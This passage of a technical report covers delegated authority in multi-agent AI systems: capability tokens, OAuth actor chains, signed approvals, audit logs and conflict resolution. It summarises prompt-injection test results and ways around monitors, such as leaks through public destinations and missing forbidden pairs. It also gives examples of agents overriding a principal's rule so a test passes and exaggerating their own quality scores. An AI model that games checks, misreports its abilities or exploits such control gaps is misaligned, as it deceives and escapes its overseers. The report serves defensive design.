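| Log subagent | Read code, payment logs and customer records | Read code and payment logs |

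The types of action shrink from reading, writing, testing and deploying to reading alone. The last row shows why the rule needs both scopes. The log analyst role normally includes access to customer records, but Ana's agent isn't allowed to open those, so it can't pass on that access. The repair subagent could pass on its right to write code, but a log analyst doesn't need it.

If an agent's rights depended only on its role, an agent could obtain rights it lacks by starting a helper. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a variant of the confused deputy problem. For example, the log subagent might start a "release" agent and have it deploy. Under the intersection rule, the release agent would get no right to deploy, because its parent has none.

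Requests between peers need the same treatment. Suppose Ben's agent asks Ana's agent to deploy the library upgrade, which Ana's agent is technically able to do. The *Five-Plane* architecture limits such an action to the rights that everyone in the chain shares, so Ana's agent may not deploy the upgrade if Ben's agent has no right to deploy. The software can apply this limit only if the records kept along the chain show that the request came from Ben.

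The rule prevents scopes from growing, but they can stay the same at every level. If every role is broad, the lowest agent still has nearly all the rights of Ana's agent. A stricter rule, proposed in an O'Reilly article, would always give a subagent fewer permissions than its parent. This seems too strict as a general rule, since a subagent that repeats a search as an independent check needs the same access as the agent it is checking.

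Attenuation is also awkward when an agent in the middle of a chain needs less authority than the one below it. In O'Reilly's example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to arrange a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make the transfer. Only the banking agent needs the right to move money. But if rights can only shrink along the chain, the bookkeeping agent must hold that right to pass it on, and an attacker who hijacked the bookkeeping agent could move money. The payer could instead issue a permission that only the banking agent can use and have the bookkeeping agent deliver it.

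Someone still has to choose the initial scope. *CAPMAS* (2026), a system for delegating privileges among agents, assumes that no finite list of privileges can cover everything people might request in ordinary language, so it retrieves the privileges whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the request. This is faster than asking a language model, but a close match may be the wrong permission. For a task that can charge customers twice, a written list like Ana's is safer.

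### A capability token from issue to revocation

AgentCap, the system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) present in *AGENTCAP*, puts these rules into signed tokens. Suppose Ana's agent wants to read the payment logs at 14:05. Its request goes to a policy engine, a separate program that doesn't rely on the model's judgement. The engine issues a token only if all of these conditions hold:

- the agent isn't in isolation because of earlier suspicious behaviour;
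- the requested permission exists in the catalogue;
- sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, have support from a trusted source;
- the policy allows the permission for the stated purpose;
- the agent's trust score is high enough;
- the agent already holds any permissions that this one depends on;
- the new permission wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

This check stops an agent from using a token issued for one purpose to do something else. It can't prove good intentions, because the model itself supplies the stated purpose.

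The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, along with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. The engine signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who issued the token and detect any change to it.

Ana's agent can pass this permission down the chain in a child token. If $a$ is the action, $r$ the resource, $b$ the number of calls, $e$ the expiry time and $d$ the number of further delegations allowed, the child's values (marked with a prime) must satisfy

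$$a' = a,\quad r' = r,\quad b' \le b,\quad e' \le e,\quad d' < d.$$

A token permits the same action on the same resource after it is passed on, so an agent narrows a subagent's authority mainly by choosing which tokens to hand over. For example, Ana's agent passes on the token for reading logs and keeps the one for deployment.

Other designs narrow the token itself. CAPMAS uses macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents on different systems, checks each narrowing by intersecting sets. The paper contrasts this with a protocol whose tokens contain logical rules that software must evaluate at every step. Sets are easier to check, though rules can probably express more complicated conditions.

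In AgentCap, the delegating agent signs each child token, which identifies the giver, the receiver and the parent token. When the log subagent tries to open the logs, a gateway in front of the tool checks each token in the chain, starting with the subagent's and working up. For each one, it checks the signature, whether the token stays within its parent's limits and whether anyone has revoked it. At the top, it checks the policy engine's signature. It also confirms that the agent using the token is the one named in it, that the call matches the permitted action and resource, and that the token has calls left. For a chain of three levels, the median time for these checks was about 0.15 milliseconds, far less than a call to a language model takes.

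The check on the agent's identity is necessary because a thief could use a token that works for anyone. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) makes the related point that possession of a token doesn't by itself tie its use to the request that led to it. Dantuluri and Sundi also built a system that binds tokens to their holders. In a test, it rejected all 200,000 forged tokens but accepted a stolen token if the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

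Revoking authority is the hardest step. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a trade-off. If a receiver can check a token on its own, revoking it early is very hard or impossible. If the receiver must ask a central service, revocation is easier, but the service must be available. A compromise is to issue tokens that last about five minutes and make agents renew them.

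With renewal, the delay can grow with the depth of the tree. Suppose Ana cancels the task at 16:00 and every renewal lasts a full five minutes. Her agent's token might remain valid until 16:05. A subagent could renew from it just before then and hold a valid token until 16:10, and an agent one level lower could hold one until 16:15. Under AgentCap's condition $e' \le e$, no child token can outlast its parent, so all the tokens expire by 16:05.

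AgentCap also revokes tokens automatically. By default, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refused or abnormal call multiplies the score by 0.7. After two such calls in a row, the agent loses its write permissions. After three, the system revokes everything and isolates the agent.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, in which a central table holds all permissions and records the parent of each one. Revoking a permission also revokes all its descendants, and a monitor refuses any action whose permission has a revoked ancestor. This matters when subagents wait in a queue, because one may become active after the main task has been cancelled. In tests of this situation, DelegateGuard refused all five late actions, while a fixed list of approved destinations allowed them all.

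A permission may also change while an agent is in the middle of a long operation. A check at the start of the task would miss the change, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for revocation to interrupt running agents. Even quick revocation can't bring back data that a subagent has already sent or undo a deployment.

### Shared logins, OAuth, tokens and relationship graphs

Capability tokens are one of several ways to represent delegated authority. The simplest way is a shared credential, such as a password or key that every agent uses. The service that accepts the credential can't tell the agents apart, and replacing it ends access for all of them.

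OAuth limits an application to named scopes, such as permission to read a repository. An extension called Token Exchange can record a chain of parties acting for one another, but Muruaga points out that it doesn't calculate a narrower scope at each step. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, builds its authorisation on OAuth. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, MCP ties each token to a particular server so it can't be reused elsewhere, but it also doesn't narrow the scope when one agent delegates to another.

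Relationship-based access control derives permissions from a graph of who is connected to what. *Overlaying Governance*, a framework from June 2026, adds agents to such a graph. To open a file, an agent needs a chain of valid delegations from a user who may open it, and an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the file. Ana's log subagent would qualify through the chain from Ana and a session in the payments project. If Ana deletes her delegation, the subagent loses access at the next check unless another valid chain remains, such as one from Ben.

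The framework comes with a proof that every agent with access has a chain leading back to a human who also has access. The proof doesn't show that each agent has less authority than the one above it, because the policy's designer decides which scopes count as narrower. On synthetic graphs with up to about 786,000 relations, the median check took under 7 milliseconds. Adding agents to the largest graph more than doubled the mean check time because a few checks were much slower. The evaluation covered the proofs and speed but included no attacks.

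| Mechanism | What it can express | How it is enforced | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | Everything the login allows, for anyone who has it | The service checks the login | Replace the credential for everyone |
| OAuth scopes | Named permissions for an application, with an expiry time | The service checks the token; developers must add narrowing between agents | Let the token expire or revoke it at the issuer |
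| Capability token | An action, a resource, a holder, a time limit and further delegation | A gateway checks the token and its chain at every call | Let it expire, or revoke it or any token above it |
| Relationship graph | Who delegated to whom, in which project and on what conditions | A central engine checks the current graph at every call | Delete the relation, and any other that gives the same access |

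These mechanisms can work together. Muruaga's design, for example, uses OAuth to establish the user's identity and initial grant, then narrows that grant for each agent. A graph suits permissions that change often, while tokens suit chains that cross between systems without a common database. All of these mechanisms depend on agents being unable to bypass the check. If the log subagent can find a production password in a file and connect directly to the server, the limits on its token won't prevent that access.

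### How the guards performed in tests

DelegateGuard, Bounded Agents and AgentCap place a check between the model and its tools, which can block an action even after an attack has misled the model. In DelegateGuard, a trusted program derives a grant from the user's task. The grant specifies the holder, the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the permitted destinations and how many further delegations are allowed. Bounded Agents adds a record of previous actions in the session and asks for human approval of high-impact actions.

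Muruaga and the AgentCap team both used AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted text meant to divert the agent. The DelegateGuard team built its own set of 45 workflows containing attacks.

| System and test | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelegateGuard, workflows over several turns | 84% | 20% | All 45 harmless tasks completed |
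| Bounded Agents, data theft in AgentDojo | 75–100% | 0% | Success rate 8.6 or 13.9 points lower |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | Success rate 3.1 points lower |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | Success rate 7.2 points lower |

The attacks and measures differ, so the results are not a ranking. Muruaga, for instance, inserted the harmful tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, which tests the guard regardless of whether a model falls for the attack. His guard was less complete against other kinds of harm. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that destroyed something, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated records or bookings.

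In a separate DelegateGuard test, two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases respectively, and the monitor blocked every attempt. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests only confirm that the software follows its own rules, since any correct monitor would block a destination that isn't on the list of allowed destinations.

The loss of useful work is a serious drawback. With Bounded Agents, the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks under attack fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 when the system refused them. AgentCap's losses on InjecAgent, a second benchmark, were 11.7 points with GPT-4o and 5.9 with GPT-5.4. In an office that handles thousands of tasks a week, losses of this size would give people a strong reason to loosen the rules.

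Loosening these limits can undo most of the protection. In DelegateGuard's tests, adding a single external destination to the grant for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed, although the monitor was unchanged. Some of the attacks that got past AgentCap with GPT-4o likewise used details that the policy did not cover.

All three papers are unreviewed preprints that report tests only on benchmarks and scripted scenarios, and AgentCap's main results come from single runs. There is less evidence on delegation than the table suggests, because AgentDojo and InjecAgent mainly test one agent using tools. For chains of agents, Muruaga ran 99 scripted scenarios with two to eight steps, and all gave the expected outcome. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in another session. These tests suggest that the rules work as designed in software, but they can't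 show how often a real company would write the right rules.

### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden one

Even perfectly enforced attenuation can allow harm when agents combine permitted actions. Suppose one of Ana's subagents may read payment logs and another may post questions on the payment library's public forum. Each action is within scope, but together the subagents could publish customers' payment details. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that how to limit the combined effect of actions is one of the main unresolved problems.

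Muruaga's answer is composition closure. The system records the types of action that agents have taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Once an agent has read confidential data, for example, no agent in that session may send anything outside the company. The system also forbids longer sequences to block detours, such as copying the data into a harmless-looking file first.

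The proof assumes that the list is complete, meaning that every forbidden outcome requires both actions in at least one listed pair. It also assumes, as with the token budget, that the system handles one request at a time. When an agent requests the second action in a pair, the system already has the first on record and refuses the request, so the outcome can't occur.

In practice, the list is the weak point. When one pair was missing from it, successful data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The history also ends with the session, so the method misses attacks spread over two sessions. Ana's and Ben's agents would probably have separate sessions, so one could read the data and the other could send it. The method also doesn't help when a single permitted action is harmful on its own. In InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded.

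Some legitimate tasks also require a forbidden pair of actions, such as reading a report and emailing it to a client. Muruaga allows the user to authorise such a pair before the session begins, but this reopens the route for that session. Ana can safely forbid reading logs and then posting outside the company, but not reading logs and then deploying, because her task requires both steps.

### Leaks through a permitted channel

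A deployment can also leak data, because outsiders can see it. If the log subagent copies a customer's details into an error message and the fix goes live, the leak uses only permitted actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot prevent such leaks if it ignores the content and amount of data and permits a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can read. The monitor may consider who is acting, for what purpose, with what kinds of data, by what operation, to what destination and under whose delegation, but a message containing a secret can match the harmless one in all those respects, so the monitor must permit both.

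This explains why 20% of attacks still succeeded against DelegateGuard. All nine of these attacks were in the code-review workflow, where the agent's legitimate output was a publicly visible comment. When the researchers treated every permitted destination as internal, the leaks disappeared.

The team tested content inspection as an alternative by comparing DelegateGuard with a monitor that blocked every message containing the secret. In 26 attacks designed to stay mostly within granted permissions, the monitor prevented every leak, while DelegateGuard allowed three. But the monitor blocked four of five legitimate tasks, and DelegateGuard blocked none. The comparison probably overstates how well content inspection works, since the monitor was looking for a known marker. A monitor in real use would have to recognise secrets that nobody had marked and that an agent might have reworded.

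Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend using permissions everywhere and checking content only at permitted destinations that outsiders can see. They leave building and testing that combination to future work, but it fits Ana's case. The log subagent could receive a token that lets it read the payment logs until 15:00 and send its report only to the repair subagent, without allowing it to delegate further. Only Ana's agent would be able to deploy. A program or a person should check the change for anything copied from the logs before Ana's agent deploys it.

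## Tracing an instruction to the person who gave it

A rule that only one agent may deploy does not specify how that agent knows when to deploy. Suppose Ana and Ben's company moves deployment to a release agent that serves every team. At 17:10 this agent receives the message "Ana approved the deployment". The message does not separate who sent it (a testing agent), who authorised the deployment (supposedly Ana), and who would carry it out (the release agent).

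*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models these relations separately. One graph shows which agents can deliver messages to which others. A second structure lists, for each protected action, the groups whose joint approval is enough. A third shows which agents can request the action from a tool, and whether the tool checks for approval first. An agent may therefore be able to deliver an approval without the right to give one, or call the deployment tool without the authority to deploy.

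### What two summaries leave out

At 16:15 Ana wrote to her agent, "You can deploy version 4f2a before 18:00 once the full suite passes on it. Leave Ben's upgrade out." Her agent told the testing agent, "Ana approves deploying the payment fix when the tests pass." After the tests ran, the testing agent told the release agent, "Tests passed. Ana approved the deployment."

The first summary left out the version, the deadline and the instruction about Ben's upgrade. The second left out the condition about the tests, which by then seemed settled. Neither agent lied, but if the release agent deploys the current main branch, Ben's upgrade will go live in Ana's name, because Ben's agent merged it at 16:30.

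The release agent can check that the message came from the testing agent, provided the messaging system authenticates senders. It can also look up which versions have passed the tests. It can't tell from the message which version Ana meant, whether she set other conditions, whether she has since changed her mind or whether she wrote anything. If it asks the testing agent to confirm, it gets the same second-hand account.

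Zhu and colleagues tested how a message's route and rewriting affect what an agent does with it. In each task, an agent received a claim, for example that a manager had approved an expense. It could request the payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Each task had two versions with identical text, but the claim was true in only one of them. In one set of comparisons, the researchers kept the final message fixed and varied only its route. None of these 27 comparisons, which covered four models, showed a large effect, defined as a difference of at least 10 percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

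When agents along the way could rewrite the message, 10 of 27 comparisons met that threshold. In one pair of routes, the rate of actions carried out on false claims was 33.3 points lower on the second route with GPT-5.4, 16.7 points lower with Claude Sonnet 5, unchanged with Nemotron 3 Super and 6.7 points higher with Llama 4 Maverick. No large effect recurred in three models. The routes also differed in more than length, so these results don't show that longer chains are worse. They suggest that a test with fixed messages can miss what happens when agents summarise.

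### From a bare claim to a checkable approval

The sentence "Ana approved the deployment" is itself the weakest evidence that she did, because anyone whose text reaches the release agent could have written it, including a customer whose words end up in a payment log.

Authenticating the sender is better, because a signature or a secured connection can prove that the testing agent sent the message. It doesn't prove that the testing agent had an approval to report. Many systems lack even this protection. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers that the surveyors tested had at least one flaw.

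Signed records of each delegation show the whole path an instruction took, as well as its last sender. *HDP* (2026) proposes a protocol for human delegation provenance in which a token records the human principal, the scope she authorised and the current session. A signed record is added to the token for each agent in the chain, and any recipient can check the whole chain with the issuer's public key and the session identifier.

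Who signs each link affects how easily a delegation record can be forged. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three designs for chains that cross between organisations. In two of them, only the receiving side signs a new link, so someone who stole the testing agent's key could record a delegation from Ana's agent that never took place. The third design also requires the delegating side's signature, so the false link fails verification. These records can help investigators after an incident, but they don't prevent prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues add that a system that combines different companies' products can't always force every agent to sign.

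Even a perfect delegation record shows only that Ana's request led to the testing agent under a certain scope. To show that she approved this deployment, she has to sign an approval for the action itself: deploy version 4f2a of the payment service, once, before 18:00. In Zhu and colleagues' scheme, software in front of the tool accepts a proof $\pi$ for an action $x$ if

$$\text{Bind}_x(\pi)\ \wedge\ \text{Fresh}(\pi)\ \wedge\ \exists\, Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x : Q \subseteq S(\pi).$$

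The first condition requires the signed text to match the requested action, its object, its version and its scope. The second requires the proof to be within its time limit. In the third, $\mathcal{Q}_x$ lists the groups whose approval is enough, and $S(\pi)$ is the set of distinct parties that signed. If the company lets any two of three senior developers approve a deployment, each pair is one such group. After Ben's merge, the main branch no longer matches the version that Ana signed, so the software blocks the deployment regardless of the messages' content.

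The approval should also work only once. Otherwise an agent could use it again after someone had withdrawn the fix and restored the old version. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks the agent's current authority, reserves the amount against any limits and issues a single-use credential. Google's Agent Payments Protocol similarly ties a user's signed mandate to a fingerprint of the transaction. Other researchers have added a single-use rule to it to stop agents from replaying a mandate.

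An approval of this kind has two weaknesses. A signature proves only that someone used the key, so if Ana's agent can sign with her key, the approval adds nothing to the agent's own word. And a valid approval can rest on a false belief. If an agent tells Ana that the tests passed when they didn't, she may sign in good faith. Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to obtain valid approval for a false claim:

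$$\kappa(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|.$$

The cut is one if Ana alone can approve and two under the two-of-three rule. This assumes that the signers have separate keys and that the honest ones never sign an unsupported claim. Two managers who rely on the same mistaken report could both sign such a claim. A higher threshold may also block legitimate work. In one of the experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 went ahead on only 0.8% of true claims under a two-of-three rule.

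Labels that follow information through a system can show what influenced a request, which signatures do not. Dantuluri and Sundi describe two systems that use such labels. CaMeL takes its plan from the user's own request and tags the data it handles. FIDES labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness and enforces rules about those labels outside the model. In Ana's case, text from the payment logs could carry the label "outside source". Any summary of that text would inherit the label, and the software would refuse to treat the summary as an approval. However, one line copied from a log is enough to mark a whole report as untrusted, even if the rest came from the company's own code. Labels are therefore best used together with signed approvals.

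### How models respond to signs of authority

These checks would matter less if models could judge for themselves whether an approval was valid. Zhu and colleagues tested this by presenting the same claims with five different cues. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model requested the protected action even though the claim was false.

| What came with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
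|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Words that assert authority | 0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| A verified source | 0 | 0 | 98.3 |
| An out-of-date or out-of-scope source | 0 | 0 | 46.7 |
| Metadata that gives no authority | 0 | 83.3 | 95.0 |

The rates for true claims were similar, as expected, since the models saw the same text in both cases. A verified source made Nemotron stop acting, even on true claims, while irrelevant metadata made it act more often. In an earlier experiment with different tasks, proof of identity combined with delegated approval had the opposite effect. The rate of requests on false claims rose by 33.3 to 41.7 points for Claude and by 33.3 to 37.5 points for Nemotron, and the rates for true claims rose about as much. Signs of authority thus changed how willing the models were to act, but did not help them tell true claims from false ones.

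A separate experiment compared what models requested with what the tool carried out. Given invalid proofs, GPT-5.4 requested the action in 0.8% of trials, Claude in none, Nemotron in 52.1% and Llama in 54.2%. The tool carried out none of these requests because it was designed to reject every invalid proof. A company should record requests as well as completed actions, because completed actions alone would have shown no difference between these four models.

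The models could see some defects, such as an old date on a proof, but only the tool could check a signature. When someone reused an old proof, requests fell by 73.3 percentage points with GPT-5.4, 40.0 with Claude and 33.3 with Nemotron, but by only 3.3 with Llama. The tasks were synthetic and not every model qualified for every experiment, so the percentages don't indicate how often such failures happen in real companies.

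### The "act" claim in OAuth Token Exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the most established format for recording a delegation chain, the "act" (actor) claim. An agent that has received a token can exchange it at an authorisation server for a new one that lets it call the next service. The server can record the exchange in the new token's "act" claim. By the time the release agent calls the deployment service, its token might contain the following.

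```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "release-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "testing-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "anas-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies Ana as the person whose authority is in use. The outermost "act" identifies the current actor, and each "act" nested inside it identifies an earlier actor, with the earliest innermost.

The standard allows the deployment service to base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the service may not refuse a request because the testing agent appears in the chain, or allow one because Ana's agent does. The service therefore cannot enforce the rule that an action may use only the rights that everyone in the chain shares. Under Token Exchange, the authorisation server would have to apply that rule before it issues the token.

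Each "act" entry in the chain only identifies an actor, and the standard gives no meaning to an expiry time inside one. The earlier actors haven't signed anything, so the recipient has to rely on the server to list them correctly. An agent may have taken part even if the chain doesn't name it, because the standard allows nested entries but doesn't define how servers must preserve them. If the token has no "act" claim, the agent is impersonating Ana, and the service can't tell from the token that an agent was involved.

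Ana's token can include a related claim, "may_act", which names the agent allowed to act for her. The server can check this claim before allowing an exchange.

### What current protocols and frameworks carry

Several proposals would make the chain more reliable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each workflow an identifier that stays the same across exchanges, and adding an agent to the chain only when it acts towards the next agent. In the "declared" versions, recipients rely on the authorisation server to report the chain correctly. In the "verified" versions, each agent also signs its step, and every token carries a cryptographic summary of the steps so far. A recipient can sign to confirm that it accepted responsibility.

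IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) has token issuers sign for each agent they added, so that a recipient doesn't depend only on the latest issuer. A companion IETF draft on actor proofs has the agents themselves sign. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common structure for the "act" claim across several kinds of token. Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, instead propose a new claim for the whole chain. All four are Internet-Drafts, which lapse after six months unless someone updates or replaces them. Because they are unfinished and overlap, a company that adopts one now may have to change its tokens later.

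The protocols that agents already use carry less information about delegation. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, MCP's authorisation specification of 28 July 2026 has no record of delegation from one agent to another, so an MCP server may not know which agents passed a request along. Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, matches tasks to agents by skill. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) reports that A2A doesn't distinguish an agent's claims about itself from claims that somebody else has verified. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, but that proposals for signing longer chains had not reached production as of April 2026.

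Dantuluri and Sundi's comparison of agent frameworks, which found no built-in limits on authority, also covers provenance. They list eight requirements: a chain traceable to a human grant, authority that narrows at each step, tokens tied to their holder, short lifetimes, regular key replacement, revocation, a tamper-evident audit record, and enforcement outside the model. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of them. MCP fully provides short lifetimes and partly meets five others. Of nine existing standards, Token Exchange and two kinds of capability token fully provide a traceable chain, but none fully provides a tamper-evident audit record.

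These ratings are the researchers' own reading of the specifications, and some are debatable. One table shows no audit support in MCP, while another shows partial support. The full rating for Token Exchange also seems generous, since Token Exchange doesn't define how to preserve or validate the chain. Still, a company that builds on these frameworks has to add its own provenance records.

### When agents report their own quality

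An agent that chooses a helper also needs to know where its information about the candidates comes from. If agents advertise quality scores to attract work, the ones that exaggerate most may get chosen first, which Prakash calls the provenance paradox. In his simulation of ten agents, three overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 on a 0-to-1 scale. Choosing the agent with the highest self-reported score gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality.

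The result follows almost directly from the set-up, since the three inflated scores were higher than every honest one and the router therefore always picked an exaggerator. A more informative finding is that self-reported scores did worse than chance in only 10 of 36 variations, mostly those in which at least 30% of the agents exaggerated considerably. With few exaggerators or small exaggerations, self-reported scores could still do better than chance.

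Prakash also ran ten reasoning tasks with real models. The candidates were Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku that was limited to one or two sentences per answer but claimed the highest score. Answers averaged 8.90 out of 10 when the model was chosen by self-reported score and 9.30 when it was chosen at random. Always choosing Sonnet, the best model, also gave 9.30, so using verified scores avoided the harm but did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten tasks and Sonnet graded the answers, including its own.

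Prakash's remedy is to store each score with its source, which may be the agent itself, the system's own measurements of past work, a trusted organisation or an outside benchmark. Ana's agent could then ignore self-reported scores when it picks a log specialist. Someone still has to issue trustworthy scores and renew them when the models change, and he leaves that infrastructure to future work. A good score for writing code is also weak evidence of skill at reading logs.

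### A usable audit record

An audit record should let someone who wasn't there answer all three questions about the message to the release agent. It must also include the original words as well as the summaries, to show what changed as the instruction was passed along. For a deployment that went as Ana wanted, the record could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | Ana's message of 16:15, word for word |
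| Delegation path | Ana, her agent, the testing agent and the release agent, with a signature from both sides of each step |
| Messages received | The text that each agent received, including both summaries |
| Approval | Deploy version 4f2a of the payment service once, before 18:00; signed by Ana |
| Evidence | The test result for version 4f2a, taken directly from the test runner |
| Request | The release agent asked to deploy version 4f2a at 17:12 |
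| Decision | Accepted; the approval was valid and unused; the version of the policy in force |
| Outcome | Version 4f2a live at 17:16; the previous version available |
| Check of the outcome | Automated test passed; no human check |

Recording the request, decision and outcome separately would reveal an agent that keeps asking for things it isn't allowed to do. The last field is based on Prakash, who records whether the result was checked by the agent itself, another agent, a tool, a person or nobody.

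Systems need a shared vocabulary so that investigators can join their records. Surapani and colleagues recommend W3C PROV, a standard for describing how something came about. It records things, activities and the agents involved, with relations such as "was derived from" and "acted on behalf of". Software can recover the whole delegation chain by following the "acted on behalf of" relations from the release agent back to Ana.

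The log itself needs protection, since an agent or employee who made a mistake might want to change it. A common method is to include in each entry a fingerprint of everything before it. If $r_i$ is entry $i$ and $H$ is a fingerprint function, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i).$$

Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside party. *Mandato* (2026) proposes this kind of arrangement under European law, with signed mandates, a chained log and officially recognised trust services, but its planned evaluation has not yet been carried out.

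Researchers have tested many of these parts separately, but there is little evidence for the complete path. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies and identifies 118 risks, only 32 of which had a response that someone had implemented or tested. The reviewers found no demonstration that authorisation and provenance controls reliably stop an invalid approval or false evidence from leading to a consequential action. In one of the studies, an invalid approval led to a booking, and planted evidence ended up in a completed transaction. Zhu and colleagues attempted an experiment across all three of their boundaries but excluded it from their results because messages from agents in the middle of the chain failed format checks.

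### Privacy and cost

A record that traces every action to Ana also shows what she did all afternoon, and may include her messages, her working hours and customer details from the payment logs. Chen and colleagues warn that stronger attribution means keeping more information about identifiable people for longer. They recommend measuring how much of this information a system keeps and whether those people can inspect, correct or limit it.

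Some recipients need only part of the record. Token Exchange advises issuers to include only the necessary data and allows pseudonyms in some cases. Prasad and colleagues offer three levels of disclosure: the recipient sees the full chain, a selected part of it or only the current agent. A recipient that sees less can also check less. If the deployment service must refuse any request that passed through an outside contractor's agent, it has to see enough of the chain to tell whether the request did so.

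Computing time is a minor concern. In Dantuluri and Sundi's test system, checking a token took about 2.6 microseconds and exchanging one took 5.4. Prakash's delegation contracts added 525 bytes to a 972-byte message, which is small compared with the text a language model normally processes. Storing and searching detailed records is a bigger burden, and so is the demand on human attention. If Ana has to sign every test run, she will probably start signing without reading.

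Surapani and colleagues suggest full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. This fits Ana's case fairly well. The deployment would get a signed approval and a complete record, and each search of the code would get a short entry. But risk may become clear only later. Reading a payment log seems routine until customer details appear on a public forum, and then investigators need to know which subagent read which lines. The company could keep fingerprints of such material in the main log and the material itself in a restricted store that it empties after a fixed period. It would have to add a secret random value before computing each fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could recover a short entry, such as a card number, by trying every possibility.

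## Resolving conflicting instructions

Good records can prove that Ana and Ben gave conflicting instructions, but the agent still has to decide which to follow. The answer depends on who disagrees with whom, because that determines who has the right to settle the conflict.

### Four kinds of conflict

| Conflict | Example | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A delegating agent against the original principal | Ana forbade any change to the library version. Her agent tells the repair subagent to change it anyway, because a test would then pass. | Ana |
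| Two principals against each other | Ana wants only her fix to go live. Ben wants his upgrade in the branch that the company deploys from. | Ana and Ben together, or someone with authority over both |
| A new instruction against work already delegated | At 15:30 Ana tells her agent to repair the refund page first. Three subagents are still working on the double charge. | Ana |
| A task against a standing rule | Ana wants the fix live by 18:00. The company requires a second developer to review every change to payment code. | Whoever is responsible for the rule |

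A delegating agent contradicts its principal only if it asks for more than the principal allowed. If Ana, the principal, permitted access to twelve files and her agent tells a subagent to read three, the subagent should comply, since an agent may delegate less authority than it was given. To recognize an instruction that exceeds what Ana allowed, the subagent needs her original words as well as its own brief.

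When Ana changes her mind, her new instruction replaces the old one, but her subagents may not have received it. A subagent that has changed two of five files may leave the code broken if it stops immediately, so Ana's agent has to tell it whether to finish, undo its changes or leave them for inspection.

### A procedure for agents

An agent can handle all four kinds of conflict in the same way.

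1. Before an action that affects other people's work, compare it with the assignment, the original principal's words, the standing rules and any plans that other agents have announced. If there is a conflict, look for a way to satisfy both sides.
2. If there isn't one, work out which kind of conflict it is and who can settle it.
3. Apply a precedence rule (a rule about which instruction prevails) if the people concerned have agreed on one that covers the case.
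4. Otherwise, pause the disputed action and ask a person who can settle it.

Conflicts are hard to detect because the wording of an instruction seldom reveals them. "Merge the upgrade when the tests pass" doesn't mention Ana or her bug. It conflicts with her task only because the company deploys from the branch that Ben's agent will change. An agent therefore has to consider what its action would prevent other people from doing.

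An agent should pause only the disputed action. Ana's agent can go on testing its fix while it waits for an answer about deployment. But the bug keeps charging customers twice in the meantime, so the agent should include a deadline in its question and say what it will do if nobody answers.

### Where precedence rules fail

The most familiar rule, to follow the person with higher authority, fails when an agent confuses seniority with authority over the matter. Suppose the head of sales tells the release agent to publish new prices at 17:00, while Ana, who is responsible for the payment service, wants nothing else to change. The head of sales is more senior than Ana but may have no authority over the payment service.

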